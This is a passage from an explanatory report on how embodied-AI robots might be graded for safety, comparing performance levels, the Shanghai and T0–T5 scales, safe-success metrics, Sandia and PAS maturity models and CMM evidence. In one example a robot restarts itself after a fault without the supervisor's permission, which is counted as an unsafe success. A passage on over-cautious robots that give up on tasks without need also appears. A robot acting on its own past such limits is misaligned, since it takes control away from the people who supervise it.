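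The ordering looks doubtful for the hazards that a stop was designed for. Suppose, using invented figures, that the warehouse robot's learned controller would swing its arm at someone once every 100 hours, and that reflection catches 99 of every 100 swings. One swing then gets through every 10,000 hours, or every two and a half years at 4,000 hours a year. A correctly specified stop at the weak end of PL e fails dangerously about once in 10 million hours. If each failure lets one swing through before someone notices, that happens about once in 2,500 years. To match the stop, reflection would have to catch all but one in 100,000 swings, which no one has shown a learned model can do.

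The result is reversed for the lemonade bottle. Suppose the kitchen robot would do something slow, gentle and harmful once every 1,000 hours. The stop prevents none of these acts, while reflection that catches 99% of them reduces the rate to one in 100,000 hours. A home robot therefore needs both the stop and reflection.

Other researchers describe safety mechanisms as complementary. According to *When AI enters the physical world, safety gets real*, an AlphaGalileo press release about a recent review, no single filter can secure a robot, and protection has to cover the whole path from sensors to movement. Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the AI less and guard it with simpler, conventionally engineered parts where possible. They accept that this is difficult when the guard must also use AI to perceive its surroundings, for example to tell a toddler from a chair.

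The Shanghai researchers have a good reply, which is that resistance and resilience are complementary and the upper levels build on the lower ones rather than replacing them. On this reading, a robot at Shanghai L4 still has its stop and still refuses to mix bleach with drain cleaner. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) even write safe AI as the mathematical product of resistance, resilience and "evolutionary capability" in *Position*, their slides for the machine-learning conference ICML. A product is zero if any of its factors is zero, so no amount of reflection could make up for a missing stop.

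This cumulative reading is the strongest case for the scale, and it answers the objection that a clever robot could outrank one with working brakes. It still ranks a proven, frozen system below one that keeps rewriting its own safeguards, an order many safety engineers would reverse. It also needs a pass mark for each level, and the definitions in *R²AI* contain none. "Has an intervention mechanism" is true of both the stop function rated PL e and the parent across the room. One maker's robot might recognise a dangerous plan nine times in ten and another's 999,999 times in a million, and both makers could label their robots "Shanghai L3".

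## Can robots be graded by how well their safety is supported by evidence?

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading, from T0 to T5, how well the evidence supports the claim that a robot is acceptably safe. The Shanghai scale ranks safety mechanisms instead. SparkLab, a laboratory belonging to the company Xspark AI, led the project, and researchers from several Chinese universities took part.

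They grade robots on "sustained safe success", which means that a robot finishes its tasks reliably while the risk stays within acceptable bounds. A robot that refused every order would be safe, but it would not qualify because it would finish no tasks.

### What a T level applies to

A T level belongs to a claim about one robot in one setting, not to a product or a family of models. The claim has six parts. For the warehouse robot they might be:

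| Part of the claim | For the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The current versions of the learned controller, scanner and safety circuit |
| Tasks | Picking cartons on an approved list |
| Body | A wheeled base and two arms with the current gripper |
| Environment | Dry level floor, even lighting, briefed adults nearby |
| Authority structure | Workers may place orders; only the supervisor may restart the robot after a fault |
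| Evidence | The tests and records for exactly this combination |

The same robot could therefore be at T3 for cartons and T0 for glass bottles. Yang, Chen and colleagues reject boundaries such as "indoor operation" as too broad because they omit factors that change the risk, like the weight of the load and how close people are.

The robot also has to stay inside the boundary during use. Before each task, software checks whether the request, the hardware, the surroundings and the supervision match the claim. It can allow the task, restrict it, refuse it or pass the decision to a person. The robot might lift a carton at full speed in an empty aisle, slow down if someone is near, and not lift at all if its scanner is faulty. The checks continue during the task because a worker may walk into the aisle after the lift begins.

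### The six levels

The requirements are cumulative, so a robot at T3 must also meet those for T1 and T2.

| Level | What the evidence supports | Fallback | What the step up to this level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, none | No claim yet | Not established | Nothing |
| T1, constrained | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour | A person who supervises continuously | Reproducible behaviour within hard physical limits |
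| T2, partial | Some skills, but not a whole task | The robot stops after a known fault, and a person takes over | Monitoring during use, clear limits on authority, a set response to each known failure |
| T3, conditional | A whole task under tested conditions | The robot recovers from specified problems or asks for help in time | Evidence for the complete task, from request to recovery |
| T4, high | Several tasks or combinations of skills | The robot, for a defined set of foreseeable failures | Handling those failures without immediate human help |
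| T5, sustained | A claim that stays justified as models, tasks and sites change | As at T4, and the operator withdraws permissions that the evidence no longer supports | A controlled process for changes and renewed checks |

A robot at T0 isn't necessarily dangerous. A video of a humanoid folding shirts supports only T0 if viewers don't know how many attempts failed or whether someone was steering the robot remotely. To reach T1, the maker has to limit the robot's speed, force and working space in a way the learned controller cannot override.

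At T2 the maker can vouch for individual skills, such as gripping a carton. At T3 the robot is responsible for the whole job, so it has to find the right shelf, pick the carton, check that it is the right one, and recover if the carton slips. It must also notice when it is in difficulty and ask for help before the carton starts to fall.

At T4, the robot can no longer rely on being rescued promptly. It must respond by itself to each failure on the maker's list by replanning, slowing down, putting down its load, backing away or ending the task. Local protection, such as the arm's stop, must keep working even if the planner, trained model or network connection fails.

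T5 concerns upkeep. A robot gets credit on the Shanghai scale for adapting its own safeguards, but on the T scale each adaptation is a reason to check whether the old evidence still applies. T5 mostly describes a well-run organisation, so it is an odd top level for a scale about robots. A maker that retrains its controller every month already needs good change control at T2, and Yang, Chen and colleagues do not specify how much better that control has to be at T5.

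### Five dimensions and the weakest one

An assessor would look at five dimensions. The first is capability, meaning whether the robot does its job well enough, including when conditions vary.

Residual risk, the second dimension, covers how often the robot breaks safety constraints, how severe the consequences are, and how many people it exposes to them. It includes unsafe successes, which an ordinary success rate would count simply as successes. System assurance covers the sensors, computers, brakes and fallbacks that have to work when the learned controller is wrong. Evidence is a separate dimension. The last dimension, deployment governance, covers who may authorise, interrupt and update the robot, and what happens after an incident.

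For good governance, Yang, Chen and colleagues want every condition that the operator monitors to have a named assumption, a signal, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and a responsible person. If the assumption is that the floor is dry, the signal could be wheel slip, the response could be to slow down within a fraction of a second, and the shift manager could be responsible. An emergency button is of little use if the person next to it lacks the information, training or time to use it.

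A robot's level "cannot exceed the least adequately supported safety-critical dimension". Strength in one dimension cannot make up for weakness in another, whether that weakness is a poor emergency stop or a failure to deliver boxes. A Chinese test follows the same logic. *聚焦应用安全 具身智能评测体系发布* (CCTV News, 2026) reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several universities asked robots to lay a lamp's power cord across a lit candle and had them generate videos of their response. One robot did not move, while the other placed the cord precisely on the flame and scored zero.

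*Overview of RoboTrust* describes a benchmark test of 19 AI models that process images as well as text. The test found no positive correlation between the models' capability and their trustworthiness.

The weakest-dimension rule compares the five dimensions but doesn't specify how to grade each one. An assessor could therefore average a robot's strong and missing safety functions into a middling grade for system assurance, which is the kind of trade-off the rule was meant to prevent. Taking the lowest grade within each dimension would mostly solve this, but then a trivial defect could lower the whole robot's grade, so someone has to decide which defects are safety-critical. Yang, Chen and colleagues don't provide a test for that. They do call all five dimensions jointly necessary, so the cautious reading is to grade the robot by the lowest of the five.

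### Four kinds of evidence

Yang, Chen and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence, each with its own limits:

| Kind | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | A proof that the wheels stop in time whatever the controller commands | The floor and brakes must behave as the equations assume |
| Statistical | An estimate of how often the cameras miss a person, with a confidence interval | The people in the test must resemble those in the aisles |
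| Empirical | Physical tests, simulations, and trials with deliberately broken sensors | Someone must have thought of the scenario |
| Operational | Two years of records from customers' warehouses | The records contain only what happened and what people reported |

The limit on statistical evidence can matter a great deal even if the robot itself never changes. Suppose the cameras miss 0.1% of standing people and 10% of crouching people. If 1% of the people in the test are crouching, the overall miss rate is

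$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.2\%.$$

At a site with mostly low shelves, where 20% of people are crouching, the same cameras miss about 2.1% of people. A narrow confidence interval around the first figure would not have revealed this difference, because it only covers random variation in sampling people like those in the test.

Empirical evidence can look broader than it is. A simulator can generate a thousand crouching workers in different jackets, but they all test the same weakness. Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore want testers to group such cases by cause before claiming good coverage. They also caution that a clean operating record may reflect little use, careful operators, poor reporting or luck.

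Combining the four kinds of evidence helps only if they don't share a mistake. If the same team labelled the training and test images, and took the brown jacket for cardboard both times, the test won't reveal the error. The maker has to set out such shared assumptions in the safety case. Yang, Chen and colleagues oppose adding the kinds of evidence into a single score, because a proof about brakes and a log of near misses have no common unit.

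### Grading the warehouse robot

Yang, Chen and colleagues use a warehouse robot as their example of T3, provided that it does specified pick-and-place tasks with tested workspaces, loads and types of object. The invented warehouse robot seems to fit the description. Suppose, though, that its maker has tested driving, gripping and lifting separately on real hardware, but has tested recovery from a dropped carton only in simulation. Suppose also that customers have reported injuries but not near misses. A plausible assessment would be:

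| Dimension | What the maker can show | Highest level it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The robot completes nearly all orders for listed cartons | T3 |
| Residual risk | Protective measures for each identified hazard, with the remaining risk within the limit the maker set | T3 |
| System assurance | The arm stops without the learned controller, but a person has to clear the load | T3 |
| Evidence | Good physical tests of single skills, weak evidence for the whole task | T2 |
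| Governance | Versioned records, a review of every update, a trained supervisor | T4 |

The average is 3, but the robot is at T2. The maker could probably reach T3 without changing the robot, by dropping a few hundred cartons in a real aisle and asking customers to log near misses. If the tests went badly, the robot would stay at T2, and the maker would know what to fix.

Another assessor might disagree with several of these grades. They could argue, for example, that two years without a serious injury is enough evidence for T3, and the definitions would not settle the disagreement.

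### A new gripper

A T level describes what the evidence currently justifies, so it can fall. Yang, Chen and colleagues list expired evidence, lost monitoring, unresolved incidents, and changes to the robot or its surroundings as reasons for a downgrade. If the monitoring service fails, for example, the robot may warrant a lower level even though nobody has touched it. *ARC* drops a robot by exactly one autonomy level when its conditions lapse, whereas the T scale does not specify how far the level falls or who decides.

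Suppose the maker leaves the software unchanged but fits a gripper that weighs two kilograms more, raising the effective mass of the arm and its carton from 10 to 12 kilograms. By the impact formula in ISO/TS 15066, the force of a blow to the chest at 0.6 metres per second rises from about 270 newtons to about 290, which exceeds the limit of 280. If the maker relied on that speed to make contact acceptable, the claim is no longer true.

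The arm may also take longer to brake, so the maker has to measure the stopping time again and perhaps trigger the stop from farther away. The grip tests no longer apply because the fingers are different. The new gripper may also block part of a camera's view. The scanner's failure data still applies. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), replacing a gripper can invalidate behaviour that rolling back the software would not restore.

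Hardware also changes without anyone deciding to change it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points to wear, which can alter the assumptions behind later safety assessments. Brake pads that stopped the arm in 0.3 seconds when new may need longer after two years, so an assessor should ask when the stopping time was last measured.

### A new model

Suppose instead that the maker keeps the old gripper and retrains the learned controller. The braking proof still holds if the rest of the system is unchanged, because it covers every command a controller could give. Tests of how the old controller handled people, cartons and unclear orders no longer count, at least until the maker has shown which of them the update could affect. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that an update can upset the calibration of the controller's monitors, so release tests have to run the new model together with its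 monitor, filter and fallback.

An update can raise a robot's average success rate and still make it more dangerous in some workplaces. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 1,000 test scenarios, and the new version passes 30 of those but fails 10 that the old one passed. The success rate rises from 95% to 97%, but if the ten new failures all involve people on ladders, the robot has become more dangerous in a warehouse with many ladders. The maker has to compare the versions scenario by scenario to find this out. How much of the two years of operating data still counts after an update is harder to determine and depends on how similar the versions are.

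Yang, Chen and colleagues want an analysis of each change, followed by targeted tests for small changes and a fuller evaluation for changes to the body, the hazards or the core behaviour. This avoids retesting everything every month, which would be very expensive. One way to organise this is to record which tests ran against which versions, so that a change marks the dependent results as out of date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) goes further by having engineers reopen the affected parts of the safety case, with an estimate for each part of what new evidence will cost. They can then rerun cheap checks automatically and save manual review for the claims that matter most.

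It is often unclear how far the effects of a change reach. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update that keeps a component's interface the same may need only local checks, while other changes can invalidate several claims that depend on the component, and researchers still have to develop principled rules for telling them apart. This is particularly hard with a learned controller, because its interface can stay the same, with camera images going in and joint movements coming out, while its behaviour around ladders changes completely.

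### A new home

The move to a kitchen leaves the hardware and software alone, yet it removes more evidence than either of the other changes.

| Evidence | New gripper | New model | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the scanner and stop circuit | Holds | Check how often the stop now acts | Check for steam, grease and spills |
| Stopping time of the arm | Lapses | Holds | Holds for the same loads |
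| Braking proof for the wheels | Check the heavier load | Holds | Lapses on wet tiles |
| Tests of picking and carrying | Lapse | Lapse where the update could matter | Lapse for pans, plates and knives |
| Supervisor's response times | Check | Check, since the errors may be new | Lapse, as there is no supervisor |
| Procedures for controlling updates | Hold | Hold | Hold, but families must be able to report problems |

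The kitchen robot is therefore at T0. It may be quite safe in a kitchen, but its maker can't yet show that with evidence. The T2 label from the warehouse would be no more relevant on the box than the PL e label was.

Some of the evidence for a robot's safety may not apply even in another warehouse. The Chinese law firm Han Kun, in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）*, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose developers tested it mainly on tidy, well-lit shelves. At a busy site with changing light, it may be much worse at recognising and avoiding obstacles, and the old tests cannot support the maker's promises about its performance there.

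### Why T3 is not SAE Level 3

The T levels are easy to confuse with SAE's levels of driving automation because their names are similar. SAE calls its Levels 2, 3 and 4 partial, conditional and high driving automation, and T2, T3 and T4 stand for partially, conditionally and highly trustworthy. Yang, Chen and colleagues print the two scales side by side, together with AgiBot's G1 to G5, but they insist that the rows are not equivalent. SAE levels describe who drives and who takes over, while T levels describe how well someone can justify relying on the robot. A prototype designed for SAE Level 4 is at Level 4 from its first day on the road, but it would be at T0 until somebody had produced evidence for it.

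A robot's generality doesn't raise its T level either. A humanoid might cook, iron and answer questions about both. If its maker updates it without regression tests and relies on the owner to shut it down, it can reach T1 at most, and only if it works within hard physical limits under constant supervision. A robot in a fenced factory cell might load, weld and inspect just three types of bracket. If a clamp jams, the robot puts the bracket down, parks its arm and carries on with the next one. Its maker has tested every foreseeable jam and controls every update. Yang, Chen and colleagues would allow this robot to reach T4 within its tightly limited domain.

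That example works only because the cell does several things. A welding arm that repeats one motion behind a fence matches the illustration of T1, a guarded industrial sequence in a restricted workspace. Even with flawless evidence from twenty years of operation, it could still fail to meet the definition of T4, which requires multiple tasks or combinations of skills and independent handling of failures. The T scale therefore combines the strength of the evidence with how much the robot does without help, so a buyer who sees "T1" can't tell whether the evidence is weak or the robot does a simple job.

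Security engineers have long kept the two separate. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. The scheme's assurance levels rise with the rigour of the evaluation, independently of the security functions claimed for the product. On a robot scale built like this, the welding arm could get the highest grade for evidence and the lowest for autonomy, and both grades would be informative.

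### Who sets the thresholds?

Yang, Chen and colleagues call their hierarchy analytical and "non-normative", meaning it doesn't set requirements for certification. It has no maximum injury rate, minimum number of trials or required confidence level. T4 requires "adequate" evidence and "accepted" residual risk, but its definition doesn't specify what counts as either.

They reply that no single threshold could suit every robot, so thresholds should be set in profiles for particular domains. A profile for warehouse picking, for instance, would define the boundary of the task, the required success and safety figures, the mandatory safeguards, the test scenarios and the strength of evidence needed. It would also specify what the operator must monitor and report, and when a robot must be reassessed or suspended. This approach is reasonable, because a robot that lifts patients and one that lifts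 cartons should not have to meet the same limit on dropped loads.

Letting each profile set its own thresholds also gives up some of the advantages of a common scale. Under ISO 13849, the required level depends on the hazard, but each level has a fixed meaning, so PL e means the same band of failure rates in a bakery as in a car plant. With separate thresholds, T3 in a warehouse could mean ten times the risk of T3 in a kitchen, or a tenth of it. The label would have to name its profile, and buyers could compare only robots graded under the same profile.

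So far there seems to be no published profile, nor any independent assessment that uses the T levels. Standards bodies are also at an early stage. Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* outlines a path towards future standards and includes a call for collaborators. The T levels come from a review of selected literature and project material, and Yang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search systematically. Xspark AI presents its work as a new approach to "trustworthy physical intelligence", so outside assessors would be especially valuable.

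Naik and colleagues, most of whom work at the Indian company Algen.AI, tried a similar scale on software. They grade AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer) from 0 to 7 stripes, and their upper levels also require evidence from actual runs. They had language models judge 30 publicly available agents from their code and documentation. When the judges saw the same evidence a second time, 27 of the 30 results were the same. When the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 results were the same. The choice of files therefore made a large difference, and the judges' consistency on the same files doesn't show that they were right. An assessor of the warehouse robot would face the same problem if the maker chose which test reports to hand over.

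In that trial, 12 of the 30 agents got no definite level because the judges had not seen the files they needed. Naik and colleagues report such cases as undetermined and give a range of possible levels. The T scale would put a robot with missing evidence at T0, the same level as a robot that tests had conclusively shown to break people's wrists.

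## How could a safety level be scored?

The T levels have no pass marks, and setting them would first require deciding what to count. Task completion alone is not enough, because a robot can swing a carton past a worker's face and still put it on the right pallet. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, therefore sort trials by whether the robot finished the task and whether it broke a safety constraint.

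### Four ways a trial can end

In a safe success, the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation of a constraint. In a safe failure, it doesn't finish but keeps people safe and can recover, for example by leaving a carton on the shelf because someone is standing in the way. In an unsafe success, it completes the task but breaks a constraint. In an unsafe failure, it doesn't complete the task and also causes harm, for example by dropping the carton on someone's foot. Constraints can also concern procedure or authority, so it is also an unsafe success if the robot restarts itself after a fault without the supervisor's permission and then delivers the boxes.

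The safe-success rate is the share of trials that end in the first way:

$$\text{safe-success rate} = \frac{\text{trials completed with no unacceptable violation}}{\text{all trials}}$$

Suppose two invented robots each attempt 1,000 picks:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe successes | 880 | 895 |
| Unsafe successes | 70 | 5 |
| Safe failures | 40 | 98 |
| Unsafe failures | 10 | 2 |
| Completion rate | 95% | 90% |
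| Safe-success rate | 88% | 89.5% |
| Trials with a violation | 80 | 7 |

Robot A has the higher completion rate. Robot B leads on safe success by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance in 1,000 trials. Neither rate shows that Robot A broke a constraint more than eleven times as often as Robot B.

The safe-success rate hides this because it lumps all other outcomes together. In 1,000 orders, a robot that gives up on 100 and one that breaks 100 wrists can both score 90%. An assessor therefore needs all four counts. Yang, Chen and colleagues would also split the safe failures into justified and unnecessary ones. If someone was in the way in 90 of Robot B's 98 safe failures, Robot B did what it should. If the aisle was empty in those cases, it is probably too cautious to be useful.

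### Severity and exposure

Even the four counts can be misleading, because they leave out severity. Suppose Robot A's 80 violations were all cases of rolling a few centimetres over a painted line in an empty aisle, while each of Robot B's seven crushed somebody's hand. Robot B would be much more dangerous, despite having fewer violations. The assessor therefore has to report how severe the violations were, including the worst one.

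Exposure can also change the comparison. Suppose instead that the violations were equally serious, but people were near Robot A in all 1,000 trials and near Robot B in only 100, and all seven of Robot B's violations happened in those 100. Near people, Robot A's violation rate is 8% and Robot B's is 7%, so most of Robot B's apparent advantage came from trials with no one nearby.

The figures also depend on what counts as "unacceptable". If passing within 50 centimetres of a person is unacceptable, Robot A may have 70 unsafe successes. If the tester relaxes the limit to 30 centimetres, perhaps 60 of those become safe successes, and the robot's safe-success rate rises from 88% to 94% without any change to the robot. Testers should fix such limits before the trials begin. It also helps if they don't work for the manufacturer, especially when they choose the scenarios or judge unclear cases.

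### Sandia's proposal

*Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026), from the US Department of Energy's Sandia National Laboratories, proposes using measurements like these to determine a maturity level. Its framework starts with a grid. One side lists NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as reliability, safety and privacy, and the other lists the stages of development, from requirements to monitoring in use. Each cell, such as "robustness at the testing stage", is something to assess. Seven groups of characteristics and six stages would make 42 cells.

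Each characteristic then gets maturity levels with their own criteria and required evidence. Darling and colleagues sketch one example, for robustness:

| Robustness level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A few test scenarios and informal claims |
| 2 | Documented scenarios covering the identified operating conditions |
| 3 | Systematic tests, with measurements guiding the choice of scenarios, and numerical bounds on performance |
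| 4 | Statistical guarantees validated across the operating domain, with monitoring in use |
| 5 | Proofs about components that combine into guarantees for the whole system |

The framework's third part is a method for handling trade-offs. For example, a more transparent model may be less accurate. Darling and colleagues want developers to quantify such trade-offs so that they can defend them to a certifier.

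These levels grade how well the maker knows the robot's robustness, not how robust the robot is. A maker could meet the description of level 4 with reliable statistics showing that its robot fails to detect one crouching worker in ten, so the framework would need a separate limit on the miss rate.

### Uncertainty and calibration

Darling and colleagues' example of a measuring mechanism is uncertainty quantification, which estimates how likely a model's output is to be wrong. One common method is to train several models for the same job and check how much their answers differ. Because the estimate is a number, a scheme can set thresholds for it. The robot can also act on it, for example by slowing down or asking a person when uncertainty is high.

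Their sample requirement is that a system "must maintain uncertainty below 0.3 in specified weather conditions". A maker could meet that with a model that is simply overconfident. The scheme therefore also has to check calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the warehouse robot's vision model labels 1,000 objects:

| Stated confidence | Objects | Correct labels | Share correct |
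|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% |

The model is well calibrated at 70% and overconfident by five points at 95%. Weighting each gap by its number of objects gives an average calibration error of four points.

A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. Suppose a model is shown 990 cartons and 10 people, and labels all of them "carton" with 99% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated because it is right 99% of the time, but it misses every person. An assessor therefore also needs the miss rate for people.

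Sandia's case study is a system that detects drones, for example near an airport. Darling and colleagues count it as embodied because its sensors sit on physical platforms and its output can trigger countermeasures, though it isn't a robot in the everyday sense. A missed drone is a security threat, but operators learn to ignore the system if it raises too many false alarms.

Real footage of every kind of drone in every kind of weather would be very expensive, so the team generates synthetic images. It finds images that the detection models are uncertain about, generates more like them, retrains the models and measures the uncertainty again. In preliminary results, the models are less likely to be right when their uncertainty is high. Darling and colleagues don't report error rates or the strength of the correlation, and they haven't yet worked out which features, such as lighting or terrain,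 cause the uncertainty.

That result is encouraging but modest, because a warning that goes off for many mistakes is useful but can still miss the confident ones. If every model in the group were trained on the same mislabelled pictures of brown jackets, they would all classify a brown jacket as "carton" and the measured uncertainty would be low.

The case study also does not explain how to turn a finding such as "model shows high uncertainty in forested terrain at dusk" into a robustness score, which is the step a maturity model needs most. Darling and colleagues raise this question but leave it open, and they have not settled how much testing is enough either.

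### Two trials of a trust scale

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), mostly from Sandia, have at least tried out a scale. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, they rate an AI system for one task on five dimensions, from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive). A system must meet every criterion for a level to get it. A high level for performance means that people understand the system's performance well, but they state that the performance may still be poor.

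They rated ChatGPT, running GPT-4, for answering questions about nuclear science. They also rated a group of PhaseNet models, which detect the arrival of earthquake waves in recordings, for use on Italian data.

| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of performance | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

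ChatGPT got only a 2 for performance because its published test results weren't for nuclear science and it gave users no measure of uncertainty. PhaseNet got a 3 because its developers had measured it on the right kind of data, with error bars. PhaseNet got a 1 for safety and security because it had no safeguards against misuse or tampering, even though its training data are public, which meets one of the level 3 criteria.

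Steinmetz and colleagues don't combine the five ratings, which seems wise. ChatGPT averages 2 and PhaseNet 1.6, but a seismologist who needs to know how often PhaseNet misses an earthquake wave would learn more from its 3 than from either average. The researchers rated both systems themselves and acknowledge that some criteria are subjective. Neither system has a body, so the trials don't show how the scale would apply to brakes or grippers.

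### Thirty questions for a robot maker

The *Physical AI Safety Maturity Model (PAS-MM)* (2026), by the independent researcher Mati Melchior, gives a single number to an organisation rather than to an individual robot. The five levels are PAS 1 (ad hoc), PAS 2 (documented), PAS 3 (compliant), PAS 4 (certified) and PAS 5 (defence in depth). Melchior links them to the safety integrity levels (SILs) and performance levels (PLs) used for safety functions.

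A company answers 30 questions about hazard analysis, software safety, hardware safety, certification, monitoring in use and incident response. Its answers add up to a score from 0 to 90, which a rubric converts to a PAS level. Melchior applied the model to about 30 organisations and found most at PAS 1 or 2, a few at PAS 3 or 4, and none at PAS 5.

This finding deserves little weight for now. It comes from a preprint by one author, and the ratings use only public information. A company that keeps its hazard analyses confidential may get the same low score as one that has never done any, so the ratings may measure openness as much as safety.

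A companion preprint, *Mapping the Physical AI Safety Gap* (2026), covers 155 organisations, 123 of them Israeli, and uses PAS levels as one of its measures. It withholds the classifications of individual companies until better data are available, so outsiders can't check them. *Towards a Physical AI Safety Certification Framework* (2026) uses an industry-wide maturity assessment as one of three arguments for a new certification scheme. The scheme would begin with a year of voluntary self-assessment, and mandatory outside certification for high-risk systems would take at least five years. One of its criteria, more concrete than a maturity level, would require makers to report β, the share of failures that disable both channels of a safety function at once.

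Because a PAS level grades the organisation, it would also be the same for the warehouse and the kitchen.

### Adding, weighting or taking the lowest

If the 30 questions carry equal weight and each category has five, a company could score 75 out of 90 with no hardware safety at all, unless the rubric sets a minimum for each category. The choice of combining rule matters a great deal. Here are three invented makers, with ratings from 0 to 5 in Melchior's six categories:

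| | Maker P | Maker Q | Maker R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Software safety | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hardware safety | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Certification | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Monitoring in use | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Incident response | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Sum** | **23** | 18 | 17 |
| **Weighted sum** (first three categories count triple) | 39 | 36 | **41** |
| **Lowest rating** | 0 | **3** | 1 |

Each rule puts a different maker first. The plain sum puts Maker P first, although its robots have no dependable way to stop. Tripling the weight of the first three categories puts Maker R first. Nobody has evidence that the right weight is 3 rather than 2, and a weight of 2 would leave Maker P first, because the two makers swap places at 2.5.

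Taking the lowest rating favours Maker Q, which is mediocre at everything. That is the most cautious result, and the T scale's weakest-dimension rule works the same way. But Maker R gets no credit for its good hardware until it improves its certification, and a single mistaken rating can decide a company's level.

Some schemes combine a sum with a cap. The SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), a questionnaire for security teams, calculates a weighted stage from 15 answers. Its instructions limit users to stage 2 for anything they cannot back up with a document, policy or metric. A robot scheme could similarly limit any maker whose robot lacks a working protective stop to the bottom level, whatever its total score.

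### Why grades don't average

Sums and averages have a deeper problem when the ratings are ordinal, meaning that the numbers give only an order. The step from level 3 to level 4 may not be as big as the step from level 1 to level 2. ITS America's *AI Self Assessment Worksheet* (2026), made for transport organisations, averages ratings from 1 to 5 within its sections. A rating of 2 means "Planning", 3 means "Foundation Building" and 4 means "Deployment". An organisation that is planning one thing and deploying another would average 3, even though it may not be building foundations for anything.

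Performance levels (PLs) show how misleading an average of levels can be, because each level corresponds to a range of failure rates. Suppose a robot has one safety function at PL a, with 5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and one at PL e, with 5 × 10⁻⁸. Their average failure rate is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is still in the PL a band, even though the midpoint between a and e is c. This is because the PL e function adds almost nothing to the total.

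The lowest-rating rule avoids this arithmetic because it uses only the order of the grades. But it assumes that a 3 for hardware is comparable to a 3 for incident response. Darling and colleagues list that comparability as an open question, and no scheme described here has established it.

### Do higher levels lead to better results?

Nobody seems to have tested whether robots from makers with higher maturity levels hurt fewer people. The best available evidence comes from software and the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), the predecessor of CMMI.

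The CMM's early history is a warning because, according to a thesis by two US Air Force captains (Flowe and Thordahl, 1994), the service proposed requiring level 3 of every bidder for its software contracts without substantial data showing that such bidders did better. Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods*, describe a later survey of 138 people in 56 organisations. At level 3, 80% rated their ability to meet schedules as good or excellent, compared with 39% at level 1, but these were people's opinions of their own employers. Goldenson and colleagues also warn that published case studies are nearly all success stories, because organisations that fail to improve rarely advertise it.

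Later studies used records of the software itself. *Effects of process maturity on quality, cycle time, and effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 products from one large company. Products developed with more mature processes had better quality, and fixing fewer mistakes saved more work than the processes added.

The most relevant study for safety is Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, because it looked at how serious the defects were. It covers 7,545 defects in an inventory system of 7.7 million lines, which one firm built while rising from CMM level 1 to level 5. The table shows the estimated share of defects found during development that were severe:

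| Type of project | At CMM level 1 | At CMM level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | 66% | 45% |
| Simple | 61% | 60% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |
| Ambiguous requirements | Little difference between the levels | |

Higher levels helped with complex projects but hardly at all with simple ones. They also helped little when the customer hadn't made clear what the software should do, although the evidence for this limit was unclear for defects found after release. The study followed one firm over two decades, so other improvements there could explain part of the benefit. Harter and colleagues checked several alternatives, including team experience and staff turnover, and found no significant effect.

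If the pattern carries over to robots, a disciplined process should help most with complicated functions that have a clear specification, such as coordinating the arm, wheels and scanner in a protective stop. It may help least with tasks such as carrying soup carefully past a child, for which nobody has managed to write down the requirement.

The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026) is much more optimistic. It draws on more than 24,000 appraisals and reports that 92% of organisations' goals had been achieved or soon would be. But the institute sells the model, and companies can pick easy goals if they set their own.

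### Gaming, false precision and disagreement

Once a level helps to win contracts, suppliers have a reason to aim for the level itself. *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, 2007) lists three problems that US defence officials had seen: suppliers worked at lower maturity levels than they had achieved in their appraisals, they did not necessarily use the appraised processes on new projects, and their ratings lasted for life. CMMI ratings now expire, which deals with only the last problem. A robot maker could likewise prepare one model carefully for assessment and then ship another, or leave out difficult tasks to raise its safe-success rate. Unannounced tests on robots bought from ordinary stock would make this harder.

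A score out of 90 also looks more exact than it is. Suppose PAS 3 began at 60 points and repeat assessments of the same company typically differed by three points. Companies scoring 59 and 61 would have different labels, although a second assessment could easily reverse them. Goldenson and colleagues note more generally that an assessment score is only one of many that the same organisation could have received.

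They also report how often assessors agree. In two trials of a software assessment standard, two teams looked at the same evidence and rated it separately. The teams gave the same rating 77% of the time in one trial and 78% in the other. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so statisticians use Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected from chance:

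$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

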